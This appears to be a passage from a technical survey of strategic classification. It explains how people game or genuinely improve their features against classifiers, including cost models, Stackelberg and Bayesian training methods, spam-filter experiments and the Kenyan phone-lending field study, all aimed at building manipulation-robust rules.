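If c₁ and c₂ are both the price of a household's books, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. The best response is to move to the accepted point with the lowest c₂ if the move costs less than g, and otherwise to stay. A classifier therefore affects who gets in only through the lowest c₂ among the points it accepts. This means that a threshold on c₂ can do as well as any other classifier, which makes training much easier.

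If staying put is free, a separable cost function must make movement free in at least one direction between any two points. Free staying put means that c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x) at every point. Suppose that moving from x to x′ has a positive cost, so that c₂(x′) > c₁(x) ≥ c₂(x). If moving back also had a positive cost, the same reasoning would give c₂(x) > c₂(x′), which is a contradiction. Squared distance is positive in both directions, so it is not separable, as Hardt and colleagues say. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) mistakenly places linear rules with quadratic costs in the separable class.

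The linear version of a separable cost, max(0, α·(x′ − x)), has another odd property. Lowering one feature pays for raising another, so an applicant can swap ten units of one for ten equally priced units of the other at no cost. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* charges for every increase and refunds nothing:

c(x, x′) = Σ αᵢ · max(0, x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

Against a linear classifier with non-negative weights, people then raise only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, wᵢ/αᵢ. The people who do this are those whose scores are below the threshold by at most g · max(wᵢ/αᵢ).

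Some features, such as holding a certificate, change all at once, and others, such as date of birth, can't change. A graph can represent these limits, with a node for every possible data point and an arrow from x to x′ if someone at x can present himself as x′. An adversary who wants acceptance moves only if his own point is rejected and an arrow leads from it to an accepted one. The graph leaves out how much effort a change takes and how much the adversary gains, and it allows two changes in a row only if it has an arrow for the combination. For yes-or-no decisions, a graph can still reproduce the outcomes of the model of Hardt and colleagues, where the decision a person receives depends only on which points he can reach for less than the gain from acceptance. Drawing an arrow to each of those points gives the same decisions but doesn't record how much effort each person used.

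The three formula-based families also let people reach combinations of features that no real case has. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) limit this by first learning a surface that the real data lie near, then letting each person move only along the flat approximation to that surface at their starting point.

### Costs and attack radii

Much work on attacks against classifiers uses a fixed radius r instead of a cost. The adversary can move anywhere within r at no cost but cannot move beyond it. In the lending example, where each point costs 1 and the loan is worth 2, applicants will move at most 2 points, so the same applicants get loans as under a radius of 2.

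The cost model and the fixed-radius model give different predictions when the stakes change. If the loan becomes worth 4, applicants who face a cost will raise their scores by up to 4 points. A threshold of 7 then admits the defaulters who started between 3 and 5, and its error rate rises from zero to 20%. A lender who had fixed the radius at 2 would not have predicted this increase.

The models also differ when people receive the score itself. With a quadratic cost, people move by C⁻¹β, so the learner can halve the manipulation by halving the weights. With a radius, they move by r · β/‖β‖, which is the full distance r however small the weights are. A radius suits an adversary whose limit is physical or technical, or one whose stakes the learner can't estimate.

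### When the change is real

A cost function can describe the effort of forging a payslip or the effort of finding a better job. What separates the two is whether the correct label changes as well. Write y(x) for the label of someone whose features really are x. The learner's target is then one of these:

gaming: E[loss(w, BR(x; w), y(x))]

improvement: E[loss(w, BR(x; w), y(BR(x; w)))]

The first is the strategic risk, and the second compares the decision with the label after the change. Suppose that raising the score in the lending example makes people able to repay, so that anyone who reaches 5 will repay. With a threshold of 5, the applicants who started between 3 and 5 raise their scores to 5, get loans and repay them. The error rate is zero, whereas it was 20% when they faked the same increase. A threshold of 7 also makes no errors, so the lender no longer has a reason to be that strict,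 and only half of the population would get a loan, compared with 70% under a threshold of 5.

In practice, a change usually alters the chance of a good outcome and doesn't guarantee one. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* gives every x a probability η(x) of a good outcome and assumes that the same function applies after people have moved. If an applicant moves from a point where 40% repay to one where 70% do, the model turns half of the would-be defaulters at the first point into people who repay, since (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5. For a single feature, where η rises steadily, the paper proves that

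best threshold without responses ≤ best with improvement ≤ best with gaming

The paper also finds that a learner who ignores improvement does better with the classifier that is optimal against gaming than with the one that is optimal when nobody responds.

All of this depends on η staying the same when people move, and past data can't establish that. For example, records may show that children from homes with many books do well at school without showing whether buying more books would help. Miller and others (2020), whose work the paper cites, count a change as improvement rather than gaming only if the feature causes the outcome. The same feature can allow both. An applicant can raise his stated income by earning more or by lying, so it is often impossible to sort features into "honest" and "fakeable". Björkegren and colleagues leave features that cause the outcome out of their model, so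 their results concern only gaming.

### What faking cost in Nairobi

Few researchers have measured manipulation costs, but Björkegren and colleagues did so in their Kenyan field experiment. Their app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use and gave each participant a randomly chosen challenge every week. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to the income, intelligence and other traits that the app predicted for them.

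- In control weeks, participants received a flat payment whatever they did.
- In simple weeks, they earned money for one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each evening text. The rate was random, and was sometimes a deduction.
- In complex weeks, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, say, high earners. Chance decided whether an ordinary or a manipulation-robust rule set the payment, and whether participants could see the rule. Those who could also had a calculator with sliders to try out different behaviour.

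The cost matrix comes from the simple weeks. Under quadratic costs, paying 1 cent per action produces 1/c extra actions a week, where c is the matrix's diagonal entry for that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents per action²) | Extra actions per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
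| Call with someone not in contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Second of average evening call | 19,761 | 0.00005 |

The order is plausible, since texts are cheaper than calls and people control the calls they make better than the ones they receive. The individual figures are less certain. A direct regression puts the effect on texts sent at 24.5 per US cent of payment, with a standard error of 16. The estimation method also pushes the costs of behaviours that hardly respond towards infinity, so the largest estimates indicate little more than the lack of a visible response. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

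These costs change the rule the learner picks. The ordinary rule for income subtracts 0.50 cents for each text sent and adds 0.66 for each call. The robust rule subtracts 0.10 for each text and adds 0.53 for each call.

Later versions of the paper revised its estimates of how much performance each kind of rule loses when it is disclosed. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, put the loss at 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones. The 2025 draft puts it at 23% and 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 points. In every version, the robust rules lose less than half as much as the ordinary ones. Both kinds of rule predicted poorly even before disclosure, because phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

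Asking people what they would do is cheaper than running an experiment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared the two methods in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. Based on the survey answers, a call was 1.4 times as costly to fake as a text, but the ratio was about 14 in the experiment. The survey's cost estimates might still have been good enough for one of the two rules the paper compares. Nobody deployed the survey-based rules. The table gives the typical error, in dollars, that the paper's behavioural model predicts for a disclosed rule.

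| Trait to predict | Ordinary rule | Robust rule, survey costs | Robust rule, experimental costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.876 | 3.644 | 3.591 |
| Intelligence | 4.988 | 4.989 | 4.975 |

The survey would have achieved about four fifths of the improvement for income and none of it for intelligence. An operator whose rule is already in use can instead vary the rule's weights at random and measure how behaviour changes, but the results then depend more on the model being correct.

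### Do people best-respond?

The Kenyan data support the model in part. Behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the payment, as quadratic costs imply, but people reacted less to deductions than to rewards, so the symmetry built into the cost matrix doesn't quite hold. When Björkegren and colleagues disclosed the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that paid, although only 17% did so by a statistically significant margin. When they hid the rule, 61% went in the opposite direction. People trying to look like high earners tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, while real high earners in the sample did the opposite.

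People may also know which features a classifier uses but misjudge their weights. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model such people, who put too much effort into some features and too little into others. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, both features have a coefficient of 1 in the cost matrix, and each person's benefit is the score. The best response adds 0.8 and 0.2 to the features, which raises the score by 0.68 and leaves 0.34 after costs. Someone who thinks the weights are equal adds 0.5 to each, which raises his score by 0.5 and leaves 0.25. His mistake helps a learner who wants to limit gaming, but a similar mistake by a creditworthy applicant who has to climb to 7 would hurt the lender. Ebrahimi and colleagues likewise find that biased agents can leave a firm better or worse off than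 rational ones, and their user studies support the hypothesis that people respond to algorithms with such biases.

Data from ordinary participants may also predict attackers' behaviour poorly. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day. A cost matrix estimated from volunteers who send a few more texts would not have described his costs.

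Another objection to assuming exact best responses is that a tiny change in the classifier can make a whole population change its behaviour at once. When each increase in a feature has a cost, everyone who moves raises the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. If a course and a year of work experience have equal costs and weights of 1.00 and 0.99, everyone who moves takes a course. If the two weights are swapped, they all choose work experience instead. A similar problem arises with yes-or-no decisions. Under a threshold of 5, the lending model puts a fifth of the population at exactly 5 and nobody between 3 and 5, whereas real populations would show a bulge and a dip.

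One repair is to let costs vary between people. Suppose that applicants' reach is spread evenly from 1 to 3 points instead of being 2 for everyone. The crowd at the threshold then changes gradually as the threshold moves, but classification is no longer perfect. A threshold of 7 now refuses some good applicants with a short reach and admits some defaulters with a long one, giving an error rate of 5%. Another is to let people see the classifier imperfectly, which Jagadeesan and others model by shifting it at random for each agent. Quadratic costs already remove the jump from one feature to another, because C⁻¹β changes smoothly with the weights, but people still pile up at a threshold.

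Levanon and Rosenfeld smooth the response for a different reason. The exact best response can jump as the classifier's weights change, so training methods that improve the weights in small steps fail. They replace the yes-or-no decision inside the adversary's calculation with a smooth curve of adjustable steepness. The smoothing is meant to make training possible, not to describe how people behave, so a classifier with low error on the smoothed responses still needs to be tested on the responses the learner actually expects.

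### Raising the price of faking

A learner may be able to change the costs as well as the classifier. Levanon and Rosenfeld give the example of a bank that uses the number of an applicant's credit cards as a feature and also issues cards. The bank can change what it costs to adjust that feature by changing its fees or eligibility rules. They choose the classifier and the cost function together, with a penalty for moving far from the original costs.

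Audits are a more direct lever. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, a firm publishes a classifier together with the probability pⱼ that it will detect a fake on each feature j. Let Δ be the difference in an applicant's utility between being accepted and being caught. With linear costs, an applicant who is s short of the threshold faces this price for faking feature j:

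s · cⱼ / wⱼ + pⱼ · Δ

The first term is the ordinary cost of the change, and the second is the expected loss from detection. The agent compares their sum with the cost of honest improvement and chooses the less costly option, provided it costs less than acceptance is worth.

In one example, an applicant can inflate his income at a cost of 0.3, overstate his assets for 0.2, or earn a credential for 0.6, and the penalty for a detected fake, Δ, is 2. If the firm detects 5% of fakes, the expected costs of the two lies are 0.4 and 0.3, so he overstates his assets. If it detects 40%, they are 1.1 and 1.0, so he earns the credential. The credential costs less than inflating income once detection passes 15%, and less than overstating assets once it passes 20%. The classifier and the costs before the penalty stay the same, so whether he games or improves depends on how much the firm checks. Auditing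 also lets the firm give more weight to an informative feature that applicants can fake.

In this model, the chance of detection depends on which features an applicant fakes, not on how much he changes them. Audits therefore affect whether he fakes a feature, but not how much he changes it if he does. If applicants differ in what they would lose by being caught, the best uniform audit rate deters only some of them.

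Applicants respond only to the product pⱼ · Δ, so rare checks with harsh penalties deter as well as frequent checks with mild ones. The two policies differ for honest people, because audits sometimes accuse them wrongly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers the reverse. In their model, welfare is highest when audits are just strong enough to deter gaming, since stronger audits harm more honest applicants without deterring anyone else.

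## Training against one known adversary

Once the learner has chosen a gain function and a cost function for a single adversary, training should find the classifier with the lowest loss on the data after that adversary has changed it. The adversary changes the data differently for each candidate classifier, so the learner can't alter the training set once and fit a model to it.

### The Stackelberg prediction game

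Brückner and Scheffer call this problem the Stackelberg prediction game. The two sides have the same kinds of costs as in the Nash prediction game, but the senders now see the weights w before they change their messages. The learner therefore looks for

the w that minimises Σ aᵢ · loss_L(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_L / 2) · ‖w‖²

where the x′ᵢ minimise Σ bᵢ · loss_S(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_S / 2n) · Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

This is a *bilevel* problem, an optimisation problem with another optimisation problem as a constraint. If the senders have several equally good responses, Brückner and Scheffer make the learner prepare for the one that hurts it most, whereas a strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the senders choose the one that is best for the learner.

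Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Limits on what a message can look like make them harder, because the senders' response may then change abruptly as w changes, leaving the learner without a usable gradient. General-purpose methods replace the inner problem with its first-order conditions (the equations that hold where no small change helps). According to Brückner and Scheffer, these methods work only on small problems and may not reach even a local optimum.

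They get around this by letting the features take any value and charging senders for squared distance. For a fixed w, a sender keeps changing message i until a further small change would no longer lower his cost. At that point the derivative of his cost is zero:

bᵢ · loss_S′(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) · w + (ρ_S / n) · (x′ᵢ − xᵢ) = 0

Here loss_S′ is the slope of the senders' loss. The first term is a multiple of w, so the change x′ᵢ − xᵢ must be one too. Every message moves along the weight vector:

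x′ᵢ = xᵢ + τᵢw, with τᵢ = −(n / ρ_S) · bᵢ · loss_S′(w·xᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ)

The senders' response to a given filter depends on only one unknown number per message, τᵢ, even in an email collection with 541,713 features, one of those Brückner and Scheffer used. If the senders' loss is convex, the right side of the equation for τᵢ never rises as τᵢ rises, so exactly one value solves it and the senders have only one best response. The learner can then minimise its own cost over the filter's weights w and all the τᵢ, with these n equations as constraints.

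The simplest case is a linear loss, where senders just want low scores. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so τ = −1/ρ_S when all messages are equally important. For example, if a filter with w = (2, 1) blocks scores above 0 and ρ_S = 10, each message moves by −0.1 × (2, 1) = (−0.2, −0.1), and its score falls by 0.1 × ‖w‖² = 0.5. A spam message that scored 0.3 then scores −0.2 and gets through.

The learner can't offset the drop by scaling up the weights, because doubling them to (4, 2) doubles the original score to 0.6 but quadruples the drop to 2. It can instead adjust its target scores on the training data. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the linear rule with the widest margin between two classes, is normally trained to score spam at 1 or more and legitimate mail at −1 or less. To allow for a drop of 0.5, the targets on the original data become 1.5 and −0.5. Brückner and Scheffer show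 that this version of the game is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. The result requires a filter with no constant term, because a constant term could add 0.5 back to every score and reduce the game to ordinary training.

A logistic loss, log(1 + e^z) for a score of z, makes the modelled sender more believable, because the sender then cares little about lowering a score that is already safe. With the same weights and the same ρ_S, a score of 3 falls by 0.46, a score of 0.3 falls by 0.26 and stays just above the spam threshold, and a score of −3 falls by only 0.02. Most legitimate mail therefore barely changes, although the model has no rule to protect it. In an experiment with ρ_S = 4, the modelled senders added 14.6 words to the average spam message and deleted 17.6, but added only 1.4 words to the average legitimate message and deleted 1.6. At ρ_S = 1,024, they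 changed fewer than two words per spam message.

The logistic version is harder to solve because the equations for the τᵢ are nonlinear and the learner's problem is no longer convex. Brückner and Scheffer prove that a solution to the problem gives a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the standard solver they use guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, which may not be optimal. The theorem also requires that every point in feature space correspond to a possible message. Their filters record only whether a word occurs, so the modelled spammer can make changes that are impossible in practice, such as adding three tenths of a word.

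### What the spam experiments measured

Brückner and Scheffer compared filters on four collections of email: 169,612 messages from an email provider, 128,117 from mailing lists and a spam trap, 108,178 from a private collection, and 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public benchmark. In each of 20 runs, they trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the 4,000 oldest. They tested the filters on the later mail, split chronologically into 20 blocks per collection, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. A filter won a comparison if its F-measure was higher by a statistically significant margin. The F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that was spam.

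| Opponent | Stackelberg, logistic loss (wins:losses) | Stackelberg, linear loss | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 69:6 | 54:6 | 72:0 |
| Logistic regression | 57:5 | 48:6 | 72:0 |
| SVM for worst-case changes | 30:18 | 23:20 | 40:6 |
| Stackelberg, zero-sum loss | 48:9 | 46:17 | 57:2 |
| Nash logistic regression | 16:14 | 17:33 | |

Filters that model a self-interested sender clearly did better than filters that model no sender. It is much less clear whether modeling the sender as moving second helps. The logistic Stackelberg filter beat the Nash filter in 16 of 80 comparisons and lost in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50, and the Nash filter had the better record against the ordinary methods. On TREC 2007, most filters performed about equally well. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the collection's short span of roughly three months, in which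 spam had little time to change.

Senders wrote the test mail between 1999 and 2010 to get past the filters then in use, so none of it was a response to these filters. The experiment therefore measures how well each filter works on later mail, which matters to anyone who runs one, but it does not measure strategic risk. Nor did anyone measure what a spammer loses by changing a message. Brückner and Scheffer chose the regularisation strengths by cross-validation on the old training mail, so ρ_S reflects what helped to predict that mail.

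The advantage was largest with few training messages and shrank as their number rose to 3,200, while the extra computing time grew. A good general-purpose regulariser would also help most when training messages are few, so some of the gain may have little to do with spammers' incentives.

### Squared losses and a guaranteed optimum

If both sides have squared losses, the learner can find the best commitment despite the problem not being convex. In this version the learner predicts a number y, and the data provider wants it to predict z instead. He minimises

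(w·x′ − z)² + γ · ‖x′ − x‖²

With α = ‖w‖²/γ, the prediction after his best response is

(w·x + αz) / (1 + α)

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the target. If α = 1, a wine seller who wants an 8 for a bottle the model would rate 5 gets a 6.5. The learner chooses the w that minimises the squared differences between these averages and the true values. Larger weights fit the original data more closely but give the provider more influence.

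Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding (2020) were the first to solve this problem to global optimality. Their method repeatedly guesses the lowest achievable error, checks the guess and halves the range of possible values. Each check requires solving a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalue. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* and found that it had to solve about 30 semidefinite programs per problem.

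Wang and colleagues need only one. Let X be the matrix of all the original inputs, with y and z now standing for the lists of true values and targets. A number μ is a lower bound on the total squared error if no w and α satisfy both

‖Xw + αz − (1 + α)y‖² < μ(1 + α)²

‖w‖²/γ = α

Each line is quadratic in w and α, so the S-lemma, a classical result about one quadratic inequality and one quadratic equation, applies. With everything moved to the left side, the pair has no solution exactly when adding some multiple of the equation to the inequality gives an expression that is never negative. This means that the expression's matrix has no negative eigenvalue, which is the constraint of a semidefinite program. The largest μ that satisfies this constraint is the lowest achievable error, and the learner can recover the weights from it. Wang and colleagues then rotate the coordinates to split the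 large matrix constraint into many small ones, roughly one per feature, which gives a second-order cone program that is much faster to solve.

With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the repeated search took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program 178 seconds and the cone program 0.37 seconds. Wang and colleagues report that the cone program was more than 20,000 times faster than the repeated search, but this excludes the 0.4 seconds needed to rotate the coordinates. Including that time, it was about 10,000 times faster. They also tested prediction on 1,599 red wines, with simulated sellers who wanted a rating of at least 6 or at least 8. The globally optimal methods had lower average errors than both ordinary regularised regression and a local solver based on Brückner and Scheffer's approach.

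In 2022, Wang and others found a change of variables that removes the need for cone programs. Define a vector r with one more entry than w:

r = ( 2w / (√γ(1 + α)), (α − 1) / (α + 1) )

The length of r is always 1, and the prediction after the provider's response is linear in r:

(√γ / 2) · x·(first part of r) + (z / 2) · (1 + last entry of r)

The learner therefore faces a least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, solve it by keeping two copies of r. One copy minimises the squared error, the other stays on the sphere, and a running correction pulls them together. The computationally heavy step, factorising a matrix, happens only once.

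| Problem (examples × features) | Cone program | Earlier iterative solver | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 × 10,000, dense | 31.1 s | 16.1 s | 16.5 s |
| 15,000 × 30,000, sparse | 342 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
| 90,000 × 30,000, sparse | 490 s | 2.8 s | 9.0 s |

The new algorithm is up to about 500 times as fast as the cone program on sparse data, where nearly all entries are zero. It is only slightly faster than the earlier iterative solver, and no faster when examples greatly outnumber features.

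The proof that the algorithm reaches a global optimum has a gap. Wei and colleagues show that the algorithm approaches a point satisfying the first-order conditions, and they argue from a duality theorem that any such point is globally optimal. But a point can satisfy these conditions without being optimal. For example, if the goal is to find the point on the unit circle around the origin that is closest to (0.5, 0), both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) satisfy the conditions, although (−1, 0) is the farthest point. An operator can check the answer after training. It is globally optimal if H + λI has no negative eigenvalue, where H is the matrix of the quadratic error and λ is the multiplier for the sphere constraint. In the reported tests, the algorithm's errors matched the cone program's to within about one part in 10,000, so the gap may rarely matter in practice.

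All these methods require a linear predictor, a known γ and a known target for each training example. They find the optimum for the training sample.

### When one threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues obtain a near-optimal classifier for yes-or-no decisions when the cost is separable, that is, max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)). In their model, a refusal counts as −1 and an acceptance as +1, so people will pay up to 2 to turn one into the other. With such a cost, a classifier affects who gets in only through s, the lowest c₂ among the points it accepts. The people who end up accepted are those with

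c₁(x) > s − 2

The rule "accept if c₂(x) is at least s" admits exactly the same people, so training becomes a search for one number:

1. For each past case, find the highest value of c₂ that a person starting there could reach for at most 2. These values, along with refusing everyone, are the candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate s, count the past cases for which the test "c₁ is at least s − 2" disagrees with the true label.
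3. Deploy the threshold with the fewest disagreements.

In the lending example, c₁ and c₂ are both the applicant's score. Suppose the records contain two people who defaulted, with scores of 3 and 4.9, and two who repaid, with scores of 5.1 and 8. The candidates are 5, 6.9, 7.1, 10 and refusing everyone, and they produce 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 errors. The algorithm picks 7.1, close to the ideal threshold of 7. (The proof sets aside people for whom the cost is exactly 2.)

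Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the classifier's accuracy after people respond is very likely to be within any chosen margin of the best any classifier could achieve. The result holds for every distribution of cases and every true labelling, including labellings that no efficient algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, their conservative sufficient condition requires about 400,000 examples.

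Gaming makes an otherwise intractable learning problem easy because every classifier ends up admitting everyone above some level of c₁, so no classifier can use the finer details of the labelling. The learner finds the best result quickly because so few are possible, but the best may be poor. If the number of books in a household is all that limits gaming, and that number is unrelated to the child's ability, a near-optimal classifier does no better than admitting everyone or nobody.

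Many costs are not separable, but a cost may still be the minimum of several separable ones, as when people can change their data in several ways and choose the one with the lowest cost. With k ways, the learner needs k thresholds, and a point must pass all of them. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to this case, but its running time grows as m^k for m examples. With 1,000 examples and three ways to change the data, that is about a billion combinations. Any cost function on a finite set of n points is the minimum of separable ones, but it may take as many as n^2 of them.

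For general costs, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best accuracy unless P = NP, even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance and the learner knows every correct label. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a set of points whose distances are all either 1.5 or 2.5. Users will move 1.5 to be accepted, but not 2.5. Accepting a point therefore also lets in all its near neighbours, including those that should be rejected, and choosing the right points to accept amounts to solving the puzzle. The margin that counts as close shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem does not rule out a fast method that always gets within, say, one percentage point of the best accuracy. It also concerns the hardest cases rather than typical ones.

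### Training on the wrong cost

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian site for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. They used 15 features and set the cost of changing each by judgement, calling the exact values "rather arbitrary". Gaining followers has a high cost, as does removing a web address or phone number, which defeats the purpose of the spam. Adding words has a tenth of that cost.

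They then deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong cost function. The simulated spammers' true cost combined a linear cost with squared distance, but the algorithm ignored the squared distance and used a randomly disturbed version of the linear part, which pointed about 23 degrees off in one set of tests. The algorithm still outperformed a linear SVM, even when spammers changed their features only a little. A hybrid did better still over a fair range of conditions. It treats the SVM's score as one more thing that is costly to fake, and so keeps some of the information that a pure cost threshold discards.

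Levanon and Rosenfeld later repeated the experiment with less reassuring results. An ordinary classifier was right 81% of the time on unaltered reviews but only about 54% of the time once spammers responded, barely above chance. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% when the true cost was almost purely linear, but fell to 50% as the share of squared distance in the cost grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method stayed at about 80% when squared distance made up at least a fifth of the cost. However, their method trained on the true cost function, which gave it a large advantage, so the comparison reflects the value of knowing the cost as much as the difference between the two algorithms.

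A purely linear cost is fragile because it lets people trade one feature for another at no cost. Unless the classifier's weights point in exactly the same direction as the cost vector α, everyone can keep making such trades until the classifier accepts them.

In another of their tests, on artificial data, a wrong model of the response did more harm than no model. The points could move only along a curve. A learner that assumed they could move freely was right 52% of the time, compared with 89% for one that ignored strategic behaviour and 98% for one that first estimated the curve.

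### Following the slope through a response

When no formula or threshold rule applies, the learner can improve its classifier in small steps, each of which must account for how the adversary's response will change. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) illustrates this with a problem in which the defender picks a number d, the attacker's best response is a = d, and the defender's loss is 7d + a². If the defender treats a as fixed, the loss always falls as d falls, so the defender keeps lowering d without limit. A defender who knows that a follows d minimises 7d + d² and stops at d = −3.5.

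To find this slope in larger problems, Naveiro and Ríos Insua let a simulated attacker improve his attack in small steps, then calculate how the final attack would change if the defence changed. Working backwards from the final attack takes about the same time however many variables the defender controls, but it requires storing every step. Working forwards avoids that storage but takes longer the more variables the attacker controls. Both versions assume that the attacker has a single best response to every defence and that his steps lead towards it.

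A yes-or-no decision gives a simulated applicant no slope to climb, so this scheme needs the smoothed decision of Levanon and Rosenfeld. Their curve runs from −1 to 1:

σ(z) = ½√((z/T + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/T − 1)² + 1)

Here z is the classifier's score, which is positive for acceptance, and the temperature T sets how gradual the curve is. As T approaches 0, the curve approaches the actual decision. The formula is one convex function minus another, so a standard iterative procedure applies. Each step replaces the convex part that makes the problem hard with a linear approximation at the current point, then solves the easier problem that results. The procedure converges to a local maximum of the applicant's smoothed payoff. Software for convex problems can then calculate how that point moves when the weights change, which gives the gradient for training. The method also works for neural networks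 whose score is linear in what people can change.

Smoothing can change the predicted behaviour considerably. Consider again the lender with a threshold of 7, where z is the score minus 7 and each point costs 1. Without smoothing, applicants within 2 points of the threshold climb to exactly 7. At T = 1, the smoothed curve never rises by more than 0.71 per point, which is less than the cost of a point, so no applicant moves. At T = 0.2, applicants within about 1.5 points climb to about 7.3, because the smoothed payoff keeps rising past the threshold. Larger weights make the curve steeper, so training can undo some of this distortion. Levanon and Rosenfeld used T = 1 in training and T = 0.2 in evaluation, so their test accuracies describe simulated users with smoothed payoffs, not exact best responses.

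Under those conditions, and with squared-distance costs, the method nearly matched the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on unaltered data, across several datasets and amounts of gaming. It can also account for other aims, such as reducing social burden, the cost that deserving applicants bear to be accepted. On credit data, a mild penalty on social burden reduced it substantially with little or no loss of accuracy. Classifiers with about the same strategic risk can evidently impose very different costs on the people they classify.

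A classifier trained this way may not be the learner's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The learner's small steps may end at a local optimum that is not the best classifier overall. The simulated adversary may also get stuck at a local maximum of his payoff, in which case he attacks less well than a real one would and the training loss is too low. Even if both searches succeed, they solve a game with smoothed payoffs, whose best commitment can differ from that of the original game.

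For a linear classifier and a squared-distance cost, the learner can get an unbiased estimate of the classifier's strategic risk by applying the exact best-response formula to fresh labelled data. This works however the learner chose the weights, provided the cost function is right. The estimate doesn't indicate how much lower another classifier's strategic risk might be.

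## Putting a probability distribution over adversary types

To train against a single known adversary, the learner needs his gain and cost functions. A spam filter meets many senders at once, and its operator can seldom say what each of them earns from a delivered message. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the learner lists K possible types, gives type k a probability p_k, and looks for the classifier with the lowest average strategic risk:

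min over w of Σ p_k · R(w; BR_k(w))

Here BR_k is the best response of type k, and R(w; BR_k(w)) is the strategic risk on that type. All types face the same classifier w.

### Two budgets and one threshold

Take an invented population whose merit x runs evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that everyone with x of at least 0.5 is qualified. Independently of x, 70% of applicants can raise their score by 0.1 and the other 30% can raise it by 0.3. They do so only if it gets them accepted. An applicant with budget b passes a threshold t if x ≥ t − b, whereas the correct rule would accept x ≥ 0.5. The errors therefore fall on everyone between 0.5 and t − b:

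error on applicants with a budget of 0.1 = |t − 0.6|

error on applicants with a budget of 0.3 = |t − 0.8|

| Threshold | Error, budget 0.1 | Error, budget 0.3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.66 | 6% | 14% | 8.4% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0% | 14% |

A lender who ignores manipulation sets the threshold at 0.5 and gets 16% of decisions wrong. The Bayesian Stackelberg threshold is 0.6, which has an average error of 6%, all from wrongly accepting applicants with the larger budget. The minimax threshold of 0.7 limits the error to 10% in either group, but its average error is 4 percentage points higher than the Bayesian choice's. If the lender could see each applicant's budget, it would use 0.6 for applicants with the smaller budget and 0.8 for those with the larger one and make no mistakes, so the 6% error comes entirely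 from not knowing who has which budget.

Setting the threshold for the average applicant is worse. The mean budget is 0.16, which would give a threshold of 0.66, but no applicant has that budget. The average error is the average distance between t and the applicants' ideal thresholds, which is smallest when t is the median of those thresholds. The best threshold is therefore 0.5 plus the median budget, and this also holds if budgets vary continuously. With only two budgets, the best threshold stays at 0.6 as long as more than half of the applicants have the smaller budget, and jumps to 0.8 once fewer than half do.

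With unequal penalties, the best threshold depends on a different percentile of the budgets. Suppose a wrongful acceptance costs the lender three times as much as a wrongful refusal. The best threshold is then 0.8, which is 0.5 plus the 75th percentile of the budgets. The expected cost is 0.14 there, compared with 0.18 at a threshold of 0.6.

The 70/30 split alone doesn't determine the error either, because budgets may be correlated with merit. Suppose that everyone with the larger budget is unqualified, as might happen if the people who need to fake have practiced it most. They still make up 30% of the population, and so 60% of the unqualified. At a threshold of 0.6, those between 0.3 and 0.5 get in, and the error is 0.6 × 20% = 12%, the lowest that any threshold achieves. The learner therefore needs a joint prior over types, features and labels. A list of the p_k is sufficient only if the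 types are independent of the features and labels.

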